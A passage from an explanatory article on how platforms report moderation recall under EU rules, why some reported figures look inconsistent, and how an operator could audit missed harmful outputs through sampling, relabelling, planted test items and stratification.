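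TikTok's recall of 0.938 also equals its 93.8% automation share. This suggests that TikTok divided automated removals by all removals and reported the result as recall. The calculation would then leave out bad videos that nobody found. The template may have encouraged this. In a passage quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, platforms are asked for "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on bad content that the software didn't remove.

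Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore be lower than TikTok's because Facebook counted more of what its software missed, so it isn't evidence that Facebook's filter is worse. YouTube's figure is harder to explain. Taken literally, it means that software removed 0.15% of the bad items among users' content, while YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. One possible reason is that YouTube counts a removal as automated only if no person was involved at any stage.

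Outside evidence also gives reason to doubt the highest figures. X reported near-perfect precision and recall, but Tonneau and colleagues, in their study of hate speech on Twitter, found no threshold that achieved both. Many tweets that were offensive but not hateful received high scores, so a filter that caught most of the hate also flagged many of them. X's figures also cover other violations, some of which are much easier to detect.

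The rules let platforms choose the basis for their accuracy figures. Agarwal and colleagues identify three options: the results of users' complaints, a new review of a sample, or a description without measurements. A platform that uses complaints can improve its score by upholding fewer of them. The rules also don't require platforms to set a target in advance, so no result counts as a failure.

Even simple counts differ between the platforms' reports and the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, Trujillo and colleagues found 29.95 million in YouTube's report on user content but 0.17 million in the database. For TikTok, they found 258.7 million in the report and 169.2 million in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as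 fully automated. A public dashboard by Kieran Maynard combines the reports of 33 services but leaves out the platforms' notes explaining their numbers.

### Auditing the 27,800 misses

A developer that wants to know its own recall has to look for bad outputs among those it delivered. User reports can set an upper limit on recall, because every confirmed report of something left up is a miss:

recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

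In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform makes a million removals and confirms 140,000 misses, so its recall is at most 87.7%. This upper limit is useful where many people see and report bad posts. The invented service correctly removes 72,200 outputs a day and misses 27,800. If users report only 100 of those misses, the upper limit is 99.9%, while the true recall is 72%.

The alternative is to label a random sample of the 99.9 million outputs that the service passes each day. About one in 3,600 is bad. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many bad outputs the sample contains. If it contains k of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 / √k. A margin of 20% requires

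k = (1.96 / 0.20)² ≈ 96

If one output in 3,600 is bad, auditors have to label about 345,000 outputs to find 96 bad ones. At a minute each and $20 an hour, that costs about $115,000. Estimating a 9% error rate among removals equally well takes fewer than 1,000 labels, which may be one reason companies publish precision more readily than recall.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the service. If output rises tenfold and the share of misses stays the same, 345,000 labels are still enough. But the operator needs a separate sample for each group it wants to measure. At the same miss rate, measuring each of 24 languages would take about 8.3 million labels.

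Auditors' mistakes can distort the estimates more than a small sample does. Suppose auditors recognise every bad output but wrongly flag 0.1% of the acceptable ones. They would flag about 345 acceptable outputs along with the 96 bad ones. The operator would then estimate about 128,000 misses a day instead of 27,800, and a recall of 36% instead of 72%. An error rate of 0.1% is far lower than anyone could expect on borderline cases.

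If the operator knew that the rate of false finds was 0.1%, it could subtract them. But if retraining raised the rate to 0.12% and the operator still subtracted 0.1%, its estimate would jump from 27,800 to about 47,800 misses a day even though the filter hadn't changed. Meta's prevalence figures are vulnerable to the same problem because they are also around 0.1%.

### Making the audit cheaper

**Relabelling** flagged outputs removes most false finds with little extra work. The auditors in the example flagged 441 of 345,000 outputs, so having an expert label all 441 again adds about 0.1% to the work. If the expert wrongly agrees with one in ten of the false finds, 35 remain, which would still inflate the estimate by about a third. A second, independent expert with the same error rate would reduce them to three or four. Relabelling doesn't recover bad outputs that the first auditors passed.

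**Planted test items**, which are known bad outputs mixed into a review queue, also show what share of bad outputs auditors miss. If auditors catch 160 of 200 planted items, their recall is about 80%, and the operator can divide the number of unplanted bad outputs they found by 0.8 to correct the estimate for those they missed.

The operator can also run planted items through the whole system. If the invented service blocks 722 of 1,000 planted items, its recall on such items is 72%, give or take three percentage points. This test is far cheaper than labelling 345,000 outputs, but the result applies only to the kinds of harm planted. Somebody must already have found or imagined each planted item, so the test will tend to leave out kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

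**Stratified sampling** means dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. The invented service can use the last check that each output passed:

| Last check before delivery | Outputs a day | Bad outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter didn't flag it | 98.9 million | 5,000 | 1 in 19,800 |
| LLM reviewer cleared it | 953,800 | 4,750 | 1 in 200 |
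| Human reviewer released it | 65,500 | 18,050 | 1 in 3.6 |

About 82% of the misses are among the million or so outputs that the first filter flagged and a later layer let through. Auditors can estimate the number of misses in this group to within 20% by labeling about 1,700 outputs. Any team that keeps records of its reviewers' decisions could do this.

Measuring the outputs that the first filter never flagged takes far more labels, about 1.9 million to estimate their 5,000 misses to within 20%. If the operator needs only the total for all three groups, it can tolerate a larger error in this one. The standard rule gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group that is bad. About 80,000 labels are then enough to estimate the total to within roughly 20%, less than a quarter of the number a simple random sample needs.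 The operator has to guess each p first, usually from a small pilot sample.

About 70,000 of those labels would go to the unflagged outputs, where auditors would expect to find only three or four bad ones. Each one they find represents about 1,400 misses in the full traffic. By chance, they might find only one, which would put the estimated total at about 24,000, or seven, which would put it at about 33,000. A single output wrongly labelled bad would add 1,400 misses to the estimate, so relabelling is even more important in a stratified sample.

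An LLM reviewer normally never reads the unflagged outputs, so running it on them can make the bad ones cheaper to find. At the prices used earlier, GPT-6 Luna could read two million of them for about $500. With a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 96 bad outputs and 100,000 acceptable ones. People could check all the flagged outputs for about $33,000, compared with about $630,000 for labelling 1.9 million outputs by hand. The operator would still need planted items to estimate what the model misses.
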